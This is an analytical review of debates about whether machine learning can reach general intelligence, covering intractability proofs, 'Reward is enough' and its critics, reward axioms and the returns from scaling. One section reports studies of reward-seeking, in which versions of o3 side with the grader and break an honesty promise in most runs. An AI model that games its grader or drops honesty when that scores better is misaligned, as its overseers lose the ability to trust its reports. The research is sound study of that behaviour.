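In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. But they argue that nobody could obtain the right program by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take far too long.

To make the argument as strong as possible, they imagine an engineer with ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and can collect error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them. Her program only has to produce human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. Her only restriction is that the method must be tractable, meaning that its running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the length of a situation's description.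 This rules out exponential methods, such as checking every possible situation. If a situation takes *n* bits to describe, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and at 300 bits that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The proof works by contradiction. Computer scientists have studied a problem in which someone receives inputs labelled "yes" or "no" and must decide whether some short program gives every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. If the engineer's method existed, it would solve this problem. She could run it on the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat guessing, she could conclude that a short correct program exists, and otherwise that none does.

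But this problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The engineer's method would therefore provide a fast way to solve them all, using random choices where helpful. Most computer scientists believe no such way exists, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that the engineer's method can't exist either, and that any human-like systems companies build in the near future will be "at best decoys".

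In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy pointed out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The labelled examples in the hard problem can follow any pattern, including patterns designed to be as hard to learn as possible. The contradiction follows only if the engineer's method can cope with all of them. But her job is to learn human behaviour, which may have a structure that makes it much easier to learn.

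The same thing happens in arithmetic. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the prime factors of an arbitrary 600-digit number, but 10⁵⁹⁹, which has 600 digits, is easy to factor because it is the product of 599 twos and 599 fives. A proof that the general problem is hard would not mean that this number is hard to factor.

Language models provide a rough test of Guerzhoy's objection, because the theorem sets a low target. Chinchilla has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a random guess would match the one a person wrote about 0.003 per cent of the time. Chinchilla typically gives that token a probability of 14 per cent, so human writing, at least, is clearly not one of the patterns that are too hard for any practical learning method.

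Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that their theorem is about how the required resources grow as situations become longer and more complicated, so success with text of one length doesn't refute it. They would be right, and writing is only part of human behaviour, but they still wouldn't have a proof about people. According to Guerzhoy, anyone repairing the argument would have to define "human-like" in precise mathematical terms and account for the fact that every learning system learns some patterns more easily than others. Transformers, for instance, might be well suited to the patterns in human behaviour, and a theorem about arbitrary patterns can't rule that out.

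## The case that a single reward signal is not enough

A machine that learns from reward doesn't have to copy people, so van Rooij's proof about learning from human examples doesn't directly apply to it. But a person or an automatic process has to express its success as a single number, called a scalar reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent beings constantly balance conflicting goals. They would replace the scalar reward with a vector reward, a list with a separate number for each objective.

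### What a weighted sum leaves out

Silver and colleagues said that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues replied that some sensible choices do not maximise any weighted combination.

Suppose a care robot has one afternoon to help two patients, Ann and Ben. If it stays with Ann, she gets 10 units of benefit and Ben gets none. If it stays with Ben, the figures are reversed. If it divides its time, it wastes some of the afternoon walking between their rooms, and each patient gets 4. Give Ann's benefit a weight of *w* and Ben's a weight of 1 − *w*:

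| Robot's choice | Ann, Ben | Weighted sum | Smaller benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with Ann | 10, 0 | 10*w* | 0 |
| Stay with Ben | 0, 10 | 10(1 − *w*) | 0 |
| Divide the time | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

One of the two weights must be at least 0.5, so staying with that patient scores at least 5. No choice of weights will make the robot divide its time, although anyone who judged the afternoon by the patient who did worse would want it to. (The robot could also alternate and give each patient an average of 5 over many afternoons, so the problem arises only for someone who cares about each afternoon.)

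A defender of scalar reward can make the reward equal to whichever benefit is smaller. The reward is still one number, and the robot now divides its time. "Reward is enough" allows this, since it does not limit rewards to weighted sums.

However, this reward is harder to learn from. Suppose the robot helps Ann for an hour and then Ben for an hour, and each gets 1 unit. In each hour, one patient gets nothing, so a reward calculated hour by hour would total 0, the same as if the robot had done nothing. The reward therefore has to depend on each patient's running total. Helping Ben then gives a reward of 1 if Ann has already had her hour and 0 if she hasn't, so the robot must remember what it has done to predict its reward. This takes little memory for one afternoon but could take a great deal over a long life with many objectives.

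Combining the benefits into a single number also loses information. From a reward of 4, the robot can't tell whether the other patient got 4 or 9. If the hospital changes its priorities, a robot that has learned about each patient's benefit separately can adapt almost at once, but one that has learned only about the combined reward may have to start again. Silver's agent could partly avoid this problem, because it also observes the patients and could learn about their benefits from what it sees. But it may have no reason to do so until the priorities change.

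Silver and colleagues treated multi-objective learning as a specialised method and maximising a single reward as the general problem. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single reward is a list of length one, so any method that works for lists of rewards also works for single rewards. They are right, but an agent with a list of rewards still needs a rule for choosing what to do. If the rule ranks all the agent's options consistently, it can usually be written as a single score. The practical question is whether designers should keep the separate rewards as well.

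Vamplew's team also looked for multiple rewards in animals. Evolution may select only for reproduction, but the animals it produces have many objectives. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. The body tracks even salt in several ways, through taste receptors, signals related to swallowing it, and detectors that monitor the blood. Some brain regions may convert these different signals to a common scale of value, but the conversion varies with the animal's state, so a thirsty animal values water more.

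Changing trade-offs between goals are weak evidence against a single reward, because one reward function can give more for water when the agent is thirsty, and Silver's agent can observe its own thirst. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that scalar reward could produce knowledge, imitation and at least simple language. Their case is stronger as engineering advice than as a refutation of the 2021 hypothesis.

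### What a reward can express

The mathematical results are about Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that reward can express all goals. Silver and his co-authors distinguished this hypothesis from their own. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, who also co-wrote "Reward is enough", showed that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience.

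Here is a small example of such a task. A guard robot walks back and forth between a front door and a back door, and shows a red or green light at each. Its owner wants the two doors to have different colours but doesn't care which door has which. Let *F* be the reward for a colour at the front and *B* the reward for a colour at the back. Red at the front and green at the back must earn more than red at both:

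$$F_{red} + B_{green} > F_{red} + B_{red}$$

So green must earn more than red at the back. But green at the front and red at the back must also earn more than green at both:

$$F_{green} + B_{red} > F_{green} + B_{green}$$

Now red must earn more than green at the back, which is a contradiction, so no set of four rewards will work. The problem disappears if the robot remembers the last colour it showed, because the owner can then reward it for changing colour at every door.

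Abel's team gave another kind of example, in which the designer cares about what an agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Two robots might always behave identically, even though one would have started a fire if it had ever found matches. Their experiences are the same, so a reward based on experience can't favour the safer robot.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and assumed that two ways of behaving are equally good if they lead to the same histories. They then proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

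| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects can be ranked or are equally good | Pursuing justice and mercy while holding that nobody can compare them |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go in a circle | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | If an apple is better than a banana, a chance of an apple is better than the same chance of a banana, other things being equal | Driving fast, within a limit on the average number of jolts |
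| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the one in the middle | Refusing any extra risk of a crash, however small, to save time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures can shrink the difference between them by a set factor but can't reverse it | Showing different colours at the two doors |

The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous. They guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on the agent's whole history. With the fifth axiom, the value *u* of an experience *t* followed by a future *h* takes a simple form:

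$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for the experience and γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, is the discount on everything after it. The guard robot's task can't take this form because green is better at the back if the robot showed red at the front, and worse if it showed green there.

The goal that breaks independence is common in engineering. Suppose a taxi company allows an average of one jolt per trip. A smooth route has no jolts, and a fast route has two but saves ten minutes. The company prefers the smooth route to the fast one because the fast one exceeds the limit. But it would rather have its taxis toss a coin between the routes than always take the smooth one, since tossing a coin averages one jolt per trip and saves five minutes. Giving each route a fixed reward can't produce both preferences, because the first requires a higher reward for the smooth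 route and the second requires a higher reward for the fast one.

These results disprove the reward hypothesis if "all goals" includes goals like these. They weaken "Reward is enough" much less, because it needs only some rewards to call for many abilities, not a reward for every goal. The paper also lets the environment respond to the agent's whole history, so its rewards need not be Markov. The guard robot's goal is therefore no problem for the paper, but the taxi company's goal would be if the aim were an agent with exactly that goal.

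### Should goals have to obey the axioms?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) questioned whether designers should accept all five axioms. They asked how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, as completeness seems to require. Independence conflicts with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Independence forbids this combination of preferences because the second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each.

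Abel and colleagues still think reinforcement learning could become the basis for a full science of intelligent agents. They advise researchers to learn what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways to describe goals.

The other two dogmas are habits of the field. One is to study environments much more carefully than agents, so there is still no standard mathematical model of an agent. "Reward is enough" shares this weakness, since it leaves almost everything about an agent's design open. The other is to treat learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop. This criticism applies to AlphaZero but not to "Reward is enough", which proposes agents that would keep adapting throughout their lives.

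### Behaviourism and economic man

Herbert Roitblat, who wrote the TechTalks criticism of "Reward is enough", compared the paper with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by a history of rewards and punishments. In *Verbal Behavior*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain language this way. If someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner would assume past rewards had taught the person to say this in response to something about the painting. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that the person could just as well have said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", and Skinner would have assumed a suitable history of rewards for that too.

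Silver and his co-authors had answered that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent build and use an internal state. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replied that even Skinner accepted inner states but considered them secondary. That is a fair point about Skinner, but inner states are not secondary in AlphaZero, whose moves would be very hard to explain without its search through future positions. Chomsky's objection is more damaging to the squirrel stories in the 2021 paper, which also require the reader to assume that each ability increased the squirrel's reward.

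Roitblat also argues that reward only selects among actions that are already available. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much it would gain. Skinner's rats could do little in their box except press a lever, and pigeons will peck at a lit key even without a reward, so the experimenters had happened to choose actions the animals were likely to try. Similarly, AlphaZero's designers gave it a network that takes in a board position and returns a probability for each move, so it can't pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor. It also has no way to represent a game such as Monopoly.

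The argument is stronger for mice than for programs that can write. A keyboard with 100 keys can produce 10⁴⁰ different strings of 20 characters, so a program that can type already has a vast number of actions available, and the hard part is finding the useful ones. Roitblat also thought a general intelligence would have to invent its own ways of representing problems, which AlphaZero's designers had done for it. A system that can write and run code can do some of this itself, though people still choose what it can sense and control.

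Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, compared the hypothesis with "economic man", an imaginary person who always seeks the greatest gain. Real people often don't fit this model. A typical innovator can expect to gain little or lose money, and many criminals would earn more over their lives from legal work. An economist can add "calling" or "fulfilment" to the innovator's reward, but then has to explain why so few people feel them.

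This is a strong objection to the idea that people maximise their income, but Silver and his co-authors did not claim that. Their hypothesis is about abilities, and an inventor who ends up poor may still have needed plenty of them. Glukhov also argued that reward could improve an existing method but never lead to a real invention, and gave error-correcting codes as an example. He thought an optimiser might learn how many times to repeat a message over a noisy line, but not to send a short mathematical summary with it so that the receiver can repair mistakes. He gave no good reason for this limit. Codes are easy to score by the number of errors they correct and the extra data they need, and a search that tries enough designs could find the better kind.

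### One brain, several signals

Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, made a more precise objection in 2021. In his view, the 2021 paper did not clearly separate evolution from learning within a single lifetime. If the learner is evolution and the reward is reproductive success, then reward was obviously enough to produce intelligence. But he thinks it is false that one reward trains a whole brain during its lifetime. In his account of the brain, which Vamplew and colleagues cite, different dopamine signals train different parts.

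His example is a young songbird. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides whether to practise or look for food should get more reward for practising when the song is bad, since that is when the bird most needs practice. A single signal can't do both, so the bird has separate ones.

A single reward signal causes a different problem for perception. A camper who wakes up and sees a huge spider running towards him may be terrified. If his whole brain learned to avoid such unpleasant moments, his visual system might learn not to notice spiders. To see accurately, it has to learn from whether its predictions are correct, regardless of how pleasant the sight is.

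A far-sighted agent might solve the bird's problem with one reward, since practice now leads to better songs later. The spider example is harder to answer, because if the fear itself is the punishment and the spider rarely bites, an agent that fails to notice spiders gets more reward.

Byrnes shows that one reward should not directly train every part of an agent. Silver and his co-authors could accept this, because they left the learning algorithm open, and Sutton has said that agents learn from all their data. But then an agent's designer has to decide which parts learn from reward and which from prediction, and "Reward is enough" gives almost no help with that decision.

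### If reward is enough, is it wise?

Vamplew and colleagues also argued that maximising a single reward would be a dangerous way to build general intelligence even if it worked. They noted that the pebble collector in "Reward is enough" closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. Glukhov raised the same worry about the kitchen robot, which could keep the kitchen clean forever by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family.

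Vamplew's team would give such systems separate objectives for safety and ethics, so that people could see how a system had traded one against another. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety, human safety and production separately could detect that it has never faced this trade-off, then shut down or ask a person. Separate objectives would help with known conflicts, but a list of objectives can omit something important as easily as a single reward can. The team admits that the approach would not guarantee control of a superhuman system.

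Both examples assume that the machine pursues what its designers reward, such as pebbles or a clean kitchen. It might instead learn to seek the approval of its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because a model that seeks approval and one that tries to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

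The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. A model that cares about users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

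The documents had to show the grader wanting something different from what someone else wanted. In early trials that presented only one preference at a time, models often assumed that everyone shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leaders must want it too. To check the final method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

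They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was among users, OpenAI's leaders and European law, with no grader involved.

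The team also tested whether a model would break an explicit promise to be honest in order to finish a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The later version was therefore honest mostly when it believed that honesty would score well, even if it believed that its developers wanted something else. In a separate experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

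This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model focus more on its grader. It is weaker evidence about finished products, which go through safety training, and about tasks unlike those in the study. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. It did not find the effect, so such training doesn't always produce it.

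Variety in training may also matter. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested the framework on several training setups. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

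Suppose a model is trained on 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful trick. Each trick is reinforced in only one-hundredth of the training, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. *Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

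"Reward is enough" relies on a rich and varied environment to produce general intelligence. If the prediction is right, the same variety will also encourage an agent to care about its reward instead of its intended task. That would make agents built this way harder to trust, but it wouldn't refute the hypothesis, since understanding how rewards are assigned also takes intelligence.

Developers can also use reward to encourage good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic health, science and education scenarios. The models improved on several broader tests of alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with OpenAI's smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B, but found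 much weaker effects in other models. They suspect their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Better scores on such tests are encouraging, but a reward-seeking model could get them too. When Højmark's team stated the conflict between grader and user explicitly in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

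## Are the returns from scale running out?

A learning method could have every part it needs for general intelligence and still fall short, because the last improvements might cost more than anyone can pay. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out this worry in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute (1/0.05 = 20), or about a million times the original amount.

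Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the field had already achieved one such halving. A second would take another million times more compute, and he thought a third would probably be out of reach. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He points out that in most areas of life, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement. Better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three every year, but in his view they don't improve the exponent.

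Ord's millionfold figure is too pessimistic in one respect. Kaplan's law has no floor, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a floor of 1.69. Chinchilla's loss is already 1.94, so under that formula no amount of compute could halve it. The part above the floor halves with roughly every hundredfold increase in compute, so a millionfold increase would halve it three times rather than once, leaving an eighth. A hundredfold increase is still a lot of compute for each halving.

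### What is left to spend

Ord thinks Sutskever and Amodei were impressed by the scaling laws because there was so much room to raise spending. A big company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a machine that could replace more than half of human labour would earn back an enormous investment.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, it grows another 70-fold roughly every three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continued, a run would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and $1.1 trillion in 2035, or about 1 per cent of the world's current annual output. The trend can therefore last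 several more years, but probably not another decade unless AI makes the world much richer.

Electricity and chips could become scarce sooner. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one. In an earlier study, Epoch judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would still be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or slightly more than two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

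Text is different because its supply is limited to what people have written. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, after allowing for poor quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. The true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

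A rough calculation shows why the date is so close. With 20 tokens for each parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla made standard, the compute *C* for a run on *D* tokens is

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2$$

By this calculation, training on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 1,350 times as many as GPT-4 used. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers will reach that amount in 2028, about five years after GPT-4's release. Companies that train smaller models for longer would run out of text sooner.

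Running out of new text wouldn't necessarily stop progress, because developers can also choose and prepare text better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from those years. They trained many small networks using these combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer collections made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and some design improvements help only in large runs. The experiment may therefore understate the contribution of better designs, but it is good evidence that a fixed supply of text can become more useful.

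Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate as they act in simulations and the real world. That would save the broad claim about scale but do little to support the 2020 version, which relied on predicting what people had written.

### The slowdown of 2024

By late 2024, some people in the industry thought pretraining had begun to disappoint. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February.

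The most influential doubter was Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that compute was still growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet", and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He suggested agents, machine-made data and test-time compute as possible successors. He also showed a chart of brain size against body size, in which human ancestors follow a steeper line than other mammals, as a hint that a different method might scale better.

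Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave some support to this view the next August. By then, several developers had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He found that progress in software tasks was somewhat faster than before, but that none of these runs had produced a very large jump.

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, and he expected a return to research, with much bigger computers. After many people took this as a prediction that progress would stop, he wrote online a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something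 important would still be missing. He thought the main thing missing was the human ability to generalise from little experience.

Sara Hooker, who had led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued more broadly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between compute and performance had become unreliable. She also argued that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict what a model can do. One of her recurring examples is Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that beats the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Researchers can also delete many of a trained network's parameters with little effect, which suggests that large networks waste capacity.

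Hooker's comparison shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's ability. It is weaker evidence about compute, because training a small model on enough text can take a lot of compute, as it did for Chinchilla. She is more persuasive when she argues that companies that only enlarge their models will lose to companies that also improve their methods, and few defenders of scale would now disagree.

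### What happened to loss in 2026

If the supply of text had been holding back the largest models, their loss should have levelled off. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements, which show the opposite. They cover base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software. The unit, log-perplexity, is the average loss per token in natural logarithms, so the figures convert into a typical probability:

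| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 published models. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published a curve in which the company's loss has also kept falling.

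These figures refute the idea that pretraining had hit a wall by 2025. Ord accepts that progress has been impressive from year to year but says it is poor for the resources spent. The charts don't refute that claim, because they plot loss against time. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of the argument. The test also covers only code, so a company could improve its result partly by putting more code into its training data.

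*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden acceleration. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the disappointing reports of 2024 reflected engineering trouble at a leading company more than a limit of the method, and the pace of 2026 is partly due to one-time catching up.

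More efficient training may also have contributed to the recent acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from getting more out of each unit of compute.

Ord had mentioned that the spending could pay for itself if the models became good enough to find better algorithms. There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration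 to AI doing research, and saw no strong diminishing returns.

Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published graph and found that it also fits a jump from Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by a more moderate acceleration. On that reading, part of the gain came from making models larger, the most traditional kind of scaling.

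### When small improvements matter a lot

The main reply to Ord is that loss is the wrong thing to count, since a slightly better predictor may be far more useful. A simple formula shows how this could happen, and critics of language models have used the same formula to argue the reverse. If a system gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent and permanent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability

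$$P = p^n$$

In talks from 2023, LeCun argued that even a very good model will almost certainly go wrong if its answer is long enough, because the chance of an error grows with each step. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps correctly 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues turned the formula round in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They asked how long a task could be if the system was to finish it half the time:

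$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

The longest manageable task is about 69 steps when per-step accuracy, *p*, is 0.99, and about 693 steps when it is 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the longest manageable task ten times as long.

Both arguments use the formula correctly. LeCun holds accuracy fixed and lengthens the task, while Sinha's team asks what happens as accuracy improves. LeCun's argument would be decisive only if accuracy per step had stopped rising or mistakes could not be corrected.

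Models can often fix their mistakes. A coding agent that mistypes a variable name, for example, can run the program, see the error message and correct the name. Suppose a model gets 1 step in 100 wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 1 step in 1,000 then leaves an unrepaired mistake, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps instead of 69, even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

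Mistakes aren't always independent either, because one can make the next more likely. Sinha's team gave models a table of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. The task required accurate execution but no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models kept an accurate total for many more steps, even when smaller ones could do a single step perfectly. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers filled a model's history with errors. Making the models larger did not stop earlier errors from leading to new ones, but models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

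METR's tests of software agents show another problem with the formula. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent succeeded about half the time overall on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. METR normally runs each task six times. If random slips were the only cause of failure and the agent had an even chance on every task, it would get the same result in all six runs on about 3 per cent of tasks. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Its success therefore depended mostly on the task. Some tasks required something GPT-5 couldn't do, and fewer random slips would not have helped with those.

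Ord has proposed a version of the formula for such agents, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* describes as a constant rate of failure for every minute a person would need to do the task. The chance of success therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that finishes half of all 10-hour tasks would finish 80 per cent of tasks lasting about 3 hours, and 99 per cent of tasks lasting about 9 minutes. The formula is a useful warning about reliability, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. But GPT-5's results show that a single failure rate can't describe every task of a given length.

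### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was behind an earlier argument. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, for example, solved fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit addition problems, while the version with 175 billion solved about 80 per cent. The possibility that further abilities might appear with scale excited its supporters and worried safety researchers.

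Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. They found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large set of benchmarks appeared under just two measures, one of which gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

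Schaeffer's team established the narrower claim that a sudden rise on a benchmark does not prove a sudden change inside the network. But an ability can still become useful abruptly, because someone who needs the right sum gets no benefit from a nearly right one. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) later found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring, and that models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

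Pachocki's forecast of further transformative abilities descends from this idea. He names the range of loss in which he expects them but does not say what they will be, so anyone can check when OpenAI reaches that range, but it will be harder to judge whether he was right.

### What time horizons can show

If ability depends on the length of task a model can finish, task length may be a better measure of progress than loss. METR defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR pays experienced programmers to do the tasks, fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

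METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching about an hour in March 2025. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

By this measure, the returns from scale look far better than in Ord's account. If the length of task a model can manage doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold a year, not much slower than the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year, about as fast as Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute, which includes better algorithms. A supporter of scale could reasonably say that task length has grown about as fast as the effort put into building the models.

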